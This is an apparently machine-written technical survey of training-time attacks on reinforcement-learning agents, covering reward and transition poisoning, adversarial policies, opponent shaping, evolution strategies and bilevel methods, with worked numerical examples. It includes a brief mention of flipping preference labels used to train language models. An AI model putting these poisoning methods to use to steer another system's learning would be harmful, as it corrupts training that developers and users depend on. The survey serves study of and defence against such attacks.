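# Training adversarial agents that manipulate learning reinforcement-learning agents

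## What does it mean to attack an agent while it is learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many steps it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Researchers have used the method for board games, robot control and recommendation systems. Learning from experience also makes the agent vulnerable. For example, a recommender that counts clicks as reward will learn from fake clicks as readily as from real ones, so whoever produces the fake clicks gains some influence over what it recommends.

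The victim is the reinforcement-learning agent under attack. The attacker is the person, algorithm or second agent that tries to make the victim learn slowly, learn badly or learn a particular behaviour. An attacker can itself be trained by trying different ways of interfering, measuring their effects on the victim and keeping the ones that work.

### A five-state chain

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy world of five squares in a row. The agent can move left or right, and moving left from the leftmost square leaves it in place. The rightmost square is the goal, where the episode ends. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal adds 1, so the last move earns 0.9 and the agent should always move right.

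Such a world is formally called a Markov decision process. It has sets of states and actions, a transition rule (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a straight walk from the leftmost square has a return of −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.656, or about 0.385.

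A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, the values of moving right in squares 1 to 4 are 0.385, 0.539, 0.71 and 0.9. Moving left in square 1 wastes a step against the wall, so its value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385, or about 0.247, which is about 0.14 less than the value of moving right. An attacker who wants the agent to keep walking into the wall has to reverse that ordering in the agent's estimates.

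The agent does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning it keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the state the agent reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If every entry starts at zero and α is 0.9, a first walk to the right lowers the entries for squares 1 to 3 to −0.09 and raises the entry for square 4 to 0.81. A second identical walk raises the entry for square 3 to about 0.56, because the update now uses the value stored at square 4. Each walk spreads information about the goal one square further back. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one so that it keeps exploring. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the standard guarantee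 that the table converges to the true optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

Suppose an attacker subtracts 1 from the reward at the goal on the first walk. The entry for square 4 becomes 0.9 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.09, the same as for any other step, so nothing in the table marks the goal as worth reaching. The chain itself has not changed, and one visit with the true reward brings the entry back to 0.80. The attacker therefore has to plan for the possibility that the victim's later experience will undo the attack.

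Other learners adjust the policy directly. Let the probability of moving right in square 1 depend on a single number θ through an S-shaped (logistic) curve. A policy-gradient method then makes the update

θ ← θ + η G ∇ log π(a | s)

where η is a step size, G is the return that followed the action, and the last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make that action more likely. At even odds this factor is 0.5 for a move to the right, so a walk with return 0.385 raises θ by about 0.19η. Practical versions replace G with the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's average choice in that state. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, made such updates safer to repeat: their method, PPO, compares an action's probability under the new and the old policy and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside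 a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. The learner can then make several passes over one batch of experience without the destructively large policy changes that repeated plain updates often cause.

The effect of an attack depends heavily on how the victim stores what it learns. A tabular learner, like the one above, has a separate entry for every state and action, so an update in one state leaves the others unchanged. A function approximator, such as a neural network, computes all the values from shared parameters. In a very crude one, the value of moving right in square x is w₀ + w₁x, and both weights start at zero. After one move from square 4 to the goal, a gradient step of size 0.05 sets w₀ to 0.045 and w₁ to 0.18. The estimate for square 4 is now 0.765, but the estimate for square 1 has also risen, to 0.225, although the update used no experience from that square. The change to square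 1 happens to help here, but shared parameters can also spread a false lesson from one state to others.

Function approximators can also fail without an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a classic example with seven states in which every reward is zero. The correct answer is to set all weights to zero, but a standard learner's weights grow without bound when it learns from experience generated by a policy other than the one it is evaluating. This happens because the learner corrects its estimates towards targets that it computes from those same estimates.

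### Frozen victims and learning victims

A test-time attack targets a victim that has finished training. For example, if the agent on the chain has learned to walk right and its designers have frozen its policy, an attacker who disguises square 3 may cause a wrong move there, but the agent walks right as before once the interference stops. A training-time attack happens while the victim is still updating its policy, so it can leave the victim with a different policy.

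*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) remains the best illustration of a test-time attack. The victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player games by playing against older versions of their opponents for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. The researchers froze the victims and used PPO to train a new opponent against them for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. The attacker could only move its own body. In one game, where a runner has to get past a blocker, the adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground and won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

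Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value. The runner now won 99% of the time against the same adversary, so the adversary, heaped on the floor, had been winning through what the runner observed, with little physical obstruction. A lifeless opponent that exerted no force won less than 1% of episodes in this game, so strangeness alone does not explain the adversary's success. In a sumo game, however, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel and outdid ordinary opponents against only one of three victims. The attack did poorly between four-legged robots, where the attacker could influence 15 of the numbers that the victim observed instead of 24.

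Freezing the victim's policy simplifies the attacker's task because the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The two-player game then reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can tackle. A victim that is still training might learn to counter the attack, so the attacker's environment would change as the victim learned.

Titles are a poor guide to which kind of attack a paper studies. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) present a test-time attack that descends from the 2019 work. They describe earlier attacks through other agents as disrupting "policy learning", but their own problem statement gives the victim a fixed policy. In their method, one language model writes candidate reward functions for the attacker, and another picks the best after short trial runs. The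 attacker then trains with extra attention to states where a mistake by the victim is especially damaging.

### From teaching to poisoning

Guiding an agent through its rewards began as a benign idea. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) asked how an interested party, such as a teacher with gold stars or a shop with discounts, should attach extra rewards to states so that the agent's best policy also suits the party. The party could only add rewards, with limits on the amount in any one state and on the expected total. Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the best incentives is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, by showing that the problem includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. In *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen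 (2009) studied the narrower problem of inducing one policy chosen in advance, the forerunner of the target policy in later attacks. When the party knows the agent's own rewards, this version is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. The agent in the 2008 paper already planned optimally in whatever environment it faced, so it had no learning process to exploit.

Attacks on deep learners during training began in 2017 with *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). Behzadan and Munir targeted a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, while it learned the video game Pong from screen images. Their attacker first trains a network on its own choice of reward to get the policy it wants to implant. It then trains a replica of the victim alongside the real one. At each step, it computes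 a small change to the pixels that makes the replica favour the action the attacker's policy would take, and it shows the victim the altered frame. The method relies on the fact that inputs altered to fool one network tend to fool others trained for the same task. This is a training-time attack because the victim keeps updating its network from the altered frames, although Zhang, Ma and colleagues list it among test-time attacks.

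Also in 2017, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained an adversary to make the learner more robust, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. The adversary applied forces to simulated robots at chosen points, such as a walker's feet, and earned reward whenever the robot lost reward. The two trained in turns, with one held fixed while the other learned. Pinto and colleagues already warned that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes the same difficulty persisting, with adversaries that converge faster than the learner and disturb it too aggressively, and a series of later methods that try to restrain them. A hostile attacker would want roughly the failures that robust training tries to avoid.

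### The threat model

Results about attacks mean little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see and change, when it can act, and what its goal is.

Attackers differ in how much they can see. A white-box attacker sees the victim's parameters or learning rule. The attacker of Zhang, Ma and colleagues knows the whole environment and reads the victim's Q-table at every step; only future random events are hidden from it. A black-box attacker sees only data such as states, actions and rewards, but black-box attackers vary widely in their access. Gleave and colleagues allowed their attacker unlimited play against the victim. Behzadan and Munir's attacker does not know the victim's network, but it knows the reward function or estimates it from behaviour. Jiang and colleagues give their attacker no power over the victim's actions, yet they find the states where mistakes lower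 the score most by replacing some of those actions with random ones and measuring the drop in score. That step seems to need a simulator in which the attacker can override the victim.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. On the chain, an attacker might alter the agent's observation by reporting square 2 when the agent stands in square 3. It might alter the reward, or it might alter the transitions by tilting the floor so that moves to the right sometimes slip back. Or it might be a second walker that controls only its own moves. The attacker in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) is even more limited and can only append extra numbers to what the victim observes.

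A phrase like "only observations and rewards" is ambiguous because it can describe what the attacker reads or what it alters, and the two often differ. Behzadan and Munir's attacker reads the game's frames, the victim's actions and the score, but alters only the frames. In the reward attacks of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, the attacker reads almost everything but alters only the reward at each step.

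Attacks also differ in timing. An adaptive attack makes changes that depend on what the victim has learned so far, while a non-adaptive attack makes the same change whenever the same move occurs. Some attackers can revise their strategy only between complete training runs of the victim, and others act once, before training starts. For example, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who flips labels in a stored set of human preferences, which developers use to train language models.

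An attacker may want to make the victim earn less reward or learn more slowly, or to steer it towards a target policy. A target policy need not cover every state. In the chain example, the attacker cares only about square 1, where it wants the agent to walk into the wall. An attacker can also steer the victim for the attacker's own benefit, as in opponent shaping, where a player chooses its moves for their effect on how the other players learn. Early opponent-shaping methods needed white-box access to the opponent, according to Lu and colleagues, but a later one did not.

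| Attack | Victim | Attacker sees | Attacker changes | When it can adapt | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Frozen | Game state, victim's actions (black-box) | Its own actions | While training against the frozen victim | Degrade |
| Jiang and colleagues | Frozen | Both players' observations (black-box) | Its own actions | While training against the frozen victim | Degrade |
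| Behzadan and Munir | Learning | States, actions, rewards (black-box) | Observations | Every step, through a replica | Steer |
| Pinto and colleagues | Learning | State of the simulation | Transitions, through added forces | In turns with the victim | Degrade, for robustness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learning | Environment and Q-table (white-box) | Rewards | Every step, in the adaptive version | Steer |
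| Lu and colleagues | Learning | Current state; a score after each run (black-box) | Extra inputs | Between complete training runs | Degrade, help or steer |
| Yang and colleagues | Learning from stored data | Data and training objective (white-box) | Preference labels | Once, before training | Steer |
| Opponent shaping | Learning | White-box at first, later black-box | Its own actions | Varies by method | Steer, for its own gain |

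### Two measures of expense

For attacks on rewards, δₜ is the change that the attacker makes at step t. The per-step bound Δ is the largest size allowed for any single change, so |δₜ| ≤ Δ at every step. Two other quantities measure how much the attack uses up overall. Total perturbation is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, |δ₀| + |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …. Time to target is the number of steps on which the victim does not yet follow the target policy.

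An attack's total perturbation does not determine its time to target. Ten changes of size 1 and a thousand changes of size 0.01 have the same total perturbation, but the victim may reach the target much sooner under one of them. An attacker may also have to keep altering rewards after the victim reaches the target, to hold it there. The time to target is then finite, while the total perturbation grows for as long as training lasts.

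Papers use "cost" for both the number of steps off target and the total perturbation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues define attack cost as the expected number of steps off target, so a cost of 30 in their experiments means 30 steps, regardless of how much reward the attacker changed. Yang and colleagues define it as the number of flipped labels, which is closer to total perturbation. The same attack may therefore have a low cost in one paper and a high cost in another.

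## How can an attacker be trained when the victim keeps changing?

An attacker's behaviour depends on parameters φ, which may be the weights of a neural network or a single number, such as the size of a bribe. The victim's behaviour depends on its own parameters θ. Each update turns the current θ into a new one, and the result depends on φ because the attacker affects what the victim learns from: θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, φ). After n updates the victim has parameters θₙ(φ), and the attacker's problem is to

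choose φ to maximise F(φ, θₙ(φ))

where F measures what the attacker wants, for example how often the victim follows a target policy, less the price of the interference. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because one optimisation (the victim's learning) sits inside another. Attacks on other deep-learning systems have the same form, according to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey: the inner loop trains a model on data that include corrupted samples, and the outer loop adjusts those samples. Many analyses replace θₙ(φ) with θ*(φ), the parameters that maximise the victim's own return under φ, and so assume that the victim has finished learning.

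A small change in φ affects F in two ways:

dF/dφ = ∂F/∂φ + (dθ/dφ)ᵀ ∂F/∂θ

The term ∂F/∂φ is the effect with the victim's parameters held fixed. The other term is the effect through the victim's learning, which multiplies the change in the victim's parameters, dθ/dφ, by how much that change benefits the attacker. An attacker can ignore this second term when the victim is frozen, because dθ/dφ is then zero. Ignoring it when the victim is learning can mislead the attacker even about whether to attack at all.

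### A one-step bonus

Suppose the victim picks action A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic function, and action B otherwise. It starts at θ = 0, where both actions are equally likely. A gives a reward of 1. B gives none itself, but the attacker adds a bonus b whenever the victim picks it. The victim's expected reward is σ(θ) + (1 − σ(θ))b, and its derivative with respect to θ is (1 − b)σ′(θ). Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ) equals 0.25 at θ = 0, one exact gradient step of size 1 gives θ = 0.25(1 − b).

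With no bonus, θ becomes 0.25 and the probability of A rises to 0.562. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.246 at that point, and each unit of bonus lowers θ by 0.25, so a small bonus lowers the probability of A by about 0.0615 per unit.

Suppose too that the attacker gains 10 if the victim picks B at its next choice, and withdraws the offer after the update. The bonus then costs 0.5b on average, since the victim picks B half the time before it learns. The attacker's objective is

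F(b) = 10 (1 − σ(0.25(1 − b))) − 0.5b

An attacker that treats θ as fixed counts only the bonus's direct effect on its objective, a slope of −0.5, so it never offers a bonus. Including the bonus's effect on θ makes the true slope at b = 0 equal to 0.615 − 0.5 = 0.115, so a small bonus improves the objective. The best bonus is about 4.85, which lowers the probability of A to 0.28.

### Making the target policy optimal

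With a permanent bonus of 0.5, the victim moves towards A more slowly, but it still ends up choosing A almost every time because A still gives more reward. With any permanent bonus above 1, it ends up choosing B. An attacker that can wait may therefore ignore how the victim learns and look for an environment in which the target policy is the best one.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, built attacks on this condition. Let ρ(π) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, π† the target policy and R the true reward function. The attacker looks for poisoned rewards R̂ that

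minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π

with ρ computed from R̂. The norm can stand for the largest single change or for the sum of all changes, and ε is the margin by which the target policy must win. With 100 states and two actions there are more than 10³⁰ rival policies. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the neighbours of the target policy, which differ from it in a single state. In this case there are 100 of them. The problem is then a convex program with linear constraints, which standard software solves, and it always has a solution.

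The size of the necessary change depends on the quantity

χ(s, a) = max(0, [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ(s))

Here the neighbour takes the non-target action a in state s, and μ(s) is the share of time it spends in s. The numerator is the advantage the attacker has to cancel. It is divided by μ(s) because a reward in a rarely visited state has little effect on the average, so the attacker has to change it by more. Lowering the reward of each non-target action by χ(s, a) always works and doesn't change the rewards along the target policy.

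In the bonus example, this means fining A by 1 + ε instead of paying for B. A bonus on B costs the attacker money every time the victim does what the attacker wants, whereas fines become rarer as the victim stops choosing A. The margin ε also matters, because the condition determines where the victim ends up but not how fast it gets there. The gradient-following victim needs about 250 updates to reduce its probability of choosing A to 5% with ε = 0.1, but only 24 with ε = 1. If it makes one choice per update, the attacker pays about 43 in total fines with the smaller margin and about 8 with the larger one, even though each fine rises from 1.1 to 2.

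For learners with a known bound on their regret, Rakhsha and colleagues could say more about speed. Regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the learner did earn. The expected number of steps off target is at most

(μₘₐₓ / ε) (expected regret + 2‖V‖)

where μₘₐₓ is the largest μ(s) among the neighbours and ‖V‖ is the largest absolute value that the target policy's value function takes, both in the poisoned environment. If regret grows more slowly than time, the fraction of steps off target shrinks to zero. The attacker must know the true rewards and transitions, but it does not need to know which algorithm the victim runs.

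Poisoning the transitions is harder. If every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions cannot make one policy better than another. When an attack is possible, one method is to redirect the non-target actions towards the state with the lowest expected return and leave the target actions unchanged.

The experiments used a chain of four states with two actions, and the attacker wanted the victim to move right in every state. Transition attacks became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85. The attacks were also tested against a learner with a proven regret bound, with results averaged over 20 runs. When the attacks did not modify the target actions, the average amount of change per step fell towards zero. The unrestricted attacks could use smaller individual changes, but they kept making them at a constant rate after the victim had learned. On a 100-state version, the reward attacks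 took less than a second to compute, and the unrestricted transition attack took about 157 seconds.

The average-reward setting leaves out ordinary Q-learning, which discounts future rewards. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of the paper, also covers discounted rewards. It lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together, which reduced the amount of manipulation needed in its experiments.

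### Poisoning an unknown environment

The constraints above contain the transition probabilities, which an outsider seldom knows. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, kept the optimality condition but let the attacker estimate what it needs from samples. Their attacker sits between the environment and the victim and sees each state, action, reward and next state. It replaces the reward r with r̄(s, a). With probability q(s, a) it also replaces the reported next state with one drawn evenly from the states that the action can reach, a set that it must know. It minimises

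½ Σ (r̄ − r)² + ½ w Σ q²

where w sets the price of altering transitions relative to rewards. Two constraints apply. The target action's value must exceed every other action's value by ε in each state, and the values must satisfy the Bellman equation of the poisoned environment:

Q̄(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ × (average of Q̄(s′, π†(s′)) over poisoned next states s′)

A common way to handle constraints is to penalize violations, as Li and colleagues did for the value gap. A penalty for violating the Bellman equation is harder to estimate because it contains the square of an average over next states. If the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, but squaring single samples gives 0.5 on average. An unbiased estimate requires two independent next states from the same state and action, and an attacker watching a live victim observes only one.

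Li and colleagues avoided the square by moving the Bellman equation into an inner problem, which finds the rewards r̄ that satisfy the equation for given Q̄ and q. The outer problem adjusts Q̄ and q. The attacker takes a small step on each of them after every batch of transitions, while the victim trains on the poisoned batch. The method is bilevel, but its inner problem computes the attacker's rewards and does not simulate the victim's learning. As in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues, the method accounts for that learning only by assuming that a large enough gap in value will lead the victim to adopt the behavior the attacker wants.

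The test used a small maze. The victim, a Q-learner, lost 1 per move and 5 for entering undesirable squares, gained 10 at the destination, and stayed in place with probability 0.7 at each step. Without interference, it turned right at the square where the two routes split. The attacker wanted it to go down, through the undesirable squares. Over five runs, the victim learned to go down, with the required value gap of 1.0. The attacker raised the reward for moving down and cut the reward for moving right, so it would have to keep altering rewards after the victim had learned the move.

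The maze setup also made the attacker's task easier, because the environment supplied a transition for every state and action at every iteration. The attacker therefore never had to wait for the victim to visit a square. Li and colleagues left a proof of convergence to future work.

### Differentiating through the victim's update

An attacker that knows how the victim learns can calculate the missing term of dF/dφ directly. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced this approach for games between learners, under the name LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Write F(φ, θ) for the attacker's expected return and W(φ, θ) for the victim's. LOLA assumes that the victim is a naive learner, one that treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment and follows the gradient of its own return in its own parameters:

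Δθ = η ∂W/∂θ

The attacker then maximises its return after that step, which for a small step is approximately

F(φ, θ + Δθ) ≈ F(φ, θ) + Δθᵀ ∂F/∂θ

Δθ depends on φ, so differentiating this expression with respect to φ gives three terms:

∂F/∂φ + η (∂²W/∂φ∂θ) ∂F/∂θ + (∂²F/∂φ∂θ) Δθ

The middle term is LOLA's correction. Its mixed second derivative measures how the attacker's parameters change the victim's gradient, and ∂F/∂θ measures how the resulting change in θ affects F. Foerster and colleagues dropped the last term to isolate how the attacker shapes the victim's step. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores it in a method meant to stay stable when both players shape each other.

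In the bonus example, the mixed derivative is −0.25 and ∂F/∂θ is −2.5, so the correction is 0.625. Adding the direct term of −0.5 gives 0.125, close to the exact slope of 0.115. The dropped term is zero here, and the small error arises because the approximation uses the logistic curve's slope before the victim's step instead of after it.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get −1 each, two who defect get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. Two naive learners ended at −1.99 each. When one of them switched to LOLA, that player got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. The LOLA player gained more, but its opponent also gained, so shaping a learner need not harm it.

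These figures come from exact gradients. When gradients are estimated from play, the correction includes a product of three noisy quantities, which are the victim's return and one gradient factor for each player. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with gradients estimated from batches of 4,000 episodes. The standard deviation across 50 runs rose from 0.19 to 0.34.

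LOLA also needs the victim's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates them by fitting a copy of the victim to its observed actions. In a coin-collecting game where players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone, pairs of learners with full access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for pairs that relied on fitted copies. Neural networks with different weights can behave the same way, so the fitted copy may respond to an update differently from the real victim.

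The attacker also has to assume the victim's step size, and *COLA* (2022) points out that the assumed rate may differ from the actual one. If the bonus victim's step size were really 0.1, the correction would be about 0.0625, a tenth of what the attacker calculated, and the bonus would lose money.

A look-ahead of one update is also short. If the attacker keeps its small bonus in place for two updates, its effect on the probability of A nearly doubles, from 0.0615 to 0.115 per unit. An attacker can in principle follow the effect through any number of updates with the recursion

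dθₖ₊₁/dφ = ∂U/∂φ + (∂U/∂θ) dθₖ/dφ

but every further update adds computation and, with sampled data, noise. According to Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, one successor to LOLA reached only 7 learning steps in the prisoner's dilemma, while a variant with exact returns and gradients reached 100. A deep learner may make thousands of updates.

### Treating the learner as an environment

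Ordinary reinforcement learning, which suffices against a frozen victim, also works against a learning one if the victim's parameters become part of the state. At step k the attacker observes the state (xₖ, θₖ), where xₖ is whatever else matters, and chooses an interference uₖ. The victim's learning rule then supplies the transition:

θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, uₖ), with the attacker maximising the expected sum of its rewards r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ

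Now φ is the policy that chooses uₖ. The victim changes by a fixed rule, so the attacker again has a Markov decision process. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* uses this construction for games and treats a whole episode of play as one step of the attacker's problem. Zhang, Ma and colleagues use it for attacks on rewards and include the victim's Q-table in the attacker's input.

The attacker does not need to know or differentiate the learning rule U, because it can learn what its actions do by trying them. It can also adapt its timing to the victim. In the bonus example, a victim at θ = 4 already picks A 98% of the time, and a given bonus moves θ only about one-fourteenth as much as at θ = 0. An attacker that observes θ can therefore learn to give bonuses early.

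The approach requires the state to include everything that affects the victim's next update. For a deep learner, that can mean millions of weights, the optimiser's running averages and any stored experience. An attacker that sees only the victim's behaviour has a partially observed problem, because two victims that behave alike may respond differently to the same interference. Each of the attacker's training episodes also covers a stretch of the victim's learning, so every episode needs a fresh victim.

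Long training runs can also make policy-gradient estimates noisy. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that when single actions correlate weakly with the return, the variance of a basic policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Discounting later rewards reduces the variance but biases the estimate if actions have lasting effects, and an attack on learning works through its lasting effects.

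### Scoring whole training runs

The attacker can avoid judging individual steps altogether. It fixes φ, lets a victim train from start to finish, records one score F(φ), and repeats this with slightly different values of φ. Evolution strategies turn such scores into a direction for improvement. If ε is a vector of random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution and s is the size of the perturbation, then

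∇ E[F(φ + sε)] = (1/s) E[F(φ + sε) ε]

In words, the attacker moves φ towards the perturbations that scored well. The formula contains no derivative of F, so the victim's algorithm may be unknown or impossible to differentiate. The gradient is that of a blurred objective, the average score in a neighbourhood of φ. Salimans and colleagues reduced the noise by testing each perturbation together with its mirror image, which gives the estimate

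(1/(2ms)) Σ [F(φ + sεᵢ) − F(φ − sεᵢ)] εᵢ

for m pairs. They also replaced the scores by their ranks so that a few extreme results could not dominate an update.

In the bonus example, training one victim with b = 0.1 and another with b = −0.1 gives probabilities of 0.556 and 0.568 for A. The difference divided by 0.2 is −0.0615, which matches the result from calculus. But if the attacker sees only one choice from each trained victim, rather than the probability, it needs about 13,000 pairs of victims to reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect. Perturbing b by 1 instead of 0.1 cuts this to about 130 pairs and shifts the estimate only to −0.0612. On a more curved objective, perturbations that large could blur detail the attacker needs.

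The noise factor in this estimate does not grow with the length of the run, so the method suits long training processes. The spread of the scores may still grow, and longer runs take longer to simulate. Having many attacker parameters can also slow training, because for general non-smooth problems the number of optimisation steps grows in proportion to the dimension of φ. Salimans and colleagues noted, however, that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the parameter count. In their experiments, they evolved policies rather than attackers. Their method matched a standard policy-gradient method on most Atari games using 3 to 10 times as much data, and taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes using 1,440 parallel workers.

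Lu and colleagues applied the method to attacks through added inputs, where each score required one complete PPO training run. On the cart-pole balancing task, they ran 1,024 rounds of evolution with 8,192 victims per round, or about 8.4 million victims. One graphics processor was enough because the victims and their environment were tiny. The same number of runs against a large model would be infeasible.

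### What each approach demands

| Approach | Information | Horizon | Variance | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality condition | Rewards and transitions, or samples of them; not the algorithm | The victim's final policy | None if the environment is known | A convex program for rewards; harder for transitions |
| Differentiation | Victim's parameters, learning rule and step size | Usually one or a few updates | High when gradients come from samples | Second derivatives, for every update covered |
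| Reinforcement learning on the learner | Victim's state, or behaviour that reveals it | Many updates | Grows with the number of decisions | Many practice runs |
| Evolution strategies | One score per run | A complete training run | Depends on noise in the scores and the dimension of φ | Very many complete runs |

The approaches also differ in whether the attacker needs practice. The optimality condition and one-step differentiation can guide an attack on a single live victim, while reinforcement learning and evolution strategies normally require many practice victims that resemble the real one. These black-box methods are the realistic choice for an attacker who has a good simulator but not the victim's parameters. An attacker who knows the environment but has only one attempt would do better with the optimality condition.

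### Bilevel methods since 2025

Research on bilevel reinforcement learning has recently weakened one objection to gradients, namely that long horizons make them too expensive. Instead of following every update, an algorithm can differentiate the victim's final answer θ*(φ). The classical formula for this is

dθ*/dφ = −(∂²W/∂θ²)⁻¹ ∂²W/∂θ∂φ

The inverse is impractical for large networks, since ∂²W/∂θ² has a row and a column for every parameter.

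*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) removes the inverse for learners that are rewarded for keeping their choices random. The ideal policy for such a learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the weight on randomness. If the bonus victim learned this way with τ = 1, its final probability of choosing A would be σ(1 − b), and a small bonus would lower that probability by 0.197 per unit, about three times the one-step effect. The calculation needs no second derivatives and no record of the victim's path.

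In *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) instead train two nearby policies, one on the learner's own objective and one on the same objective with a small amount c of the outer objective mixed in. The difference between the policies, divided by c, shows how the learner responds. Dividing by a small c would magnify sampling noise, so the algorithm evaluates both policies on shared trajectories. Both 2026 papers prove that the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, measured as the squared size of the outer gradient, compared with the inverse cube in the best comparable guarantee from 2025. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as many samples instead of 8.

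These results help an attacker less than one might expect from the rates. Both papers are aimed at reward learning from human preferences, where one developer runs both loops. An attacker cannot make a real victim train a second, slightly altered policy, so the attacker would have to work on a replica. The guarantees also concern a learner at or near an optimum, but Gaur and colleagues constructed a smooth policy class in which a learner can stall at a point that is not optimal, even though the class of value functions can represent the true values exactly. More generally, *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) reports that most analyses still require smoothness, convexity or other strong conditions on the inner problem.

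Hu, Sun and Zheng did use such a method for an attack, in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026). Their victim plans with a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and a developer periodically fine-tunes it on new data. The attacker may alter the recorded next state in up to 10% of 5,000 fine-tuning transitions. Differentiating through the fine-tuning and the planning together proved intractable, so Hu and colleagues split the attack into two stages. The first uses first-order bilevel optimisation to find a world model that stays close to the truth but makes the planner choose poor actions. The second alters the data so that the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning points towards that model.

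In a simulated dog-running task, the optimised attack lowered the return from 637 to 478, while an attack aimed at random changes lowered it to 607. Installing the harmful model directly lowered it to 270, so much of the planned damage was lost when the attacker had to produce that model through poisoned data. Optimisation did not always help. On a robotic pushing task, the random attack did more damage on average, lowering the return from 1,784 to 1,476, compared with 1,641 for the optimised attack. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture, initial weights and training loss. Hu and colleagues chose each harmful model without checking how easily poisoned data could produce it, and they name optimising the two stages together as the next step.

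## Can an attacker control a learner by adding only extra inputs?

Attacks on rewards and transitions change the task itself. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could still affect what a victim learns if it could only append extra numbers, called messages, to the victim's observation. On the five-square chain, an agent in square 3 might observe (3, 0.7) instead of 3. The squares, moves and rewards stay the same, so an agent that ignored the second number would learn exactly as before.

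Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when another player observes it but it has no direct effect on payoffs or the state of the game. The approach grew out of M-FOS, the method of *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, in which a player influenced a learning opponent through moves that did change the payoffs. Jakob Foerster, a co-author of both papers, told the podcast TalkRL in 2023 that it was "mind boggling" that an attacker this constrained could still succeed.

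### The setting

The attacker chooses a function f that assigns a message to every state. When the environment is in state s, the victim observes the pair (s, f(s)) and takes an action a. The environment then draws the next state from P(s′ | s, a) and returns the reward R(s, a), neither of which depends on the message. Lu and colleagues call this a Cheap Talk MDP. The attacker must fix the function's parameters φ before the victim starts training.

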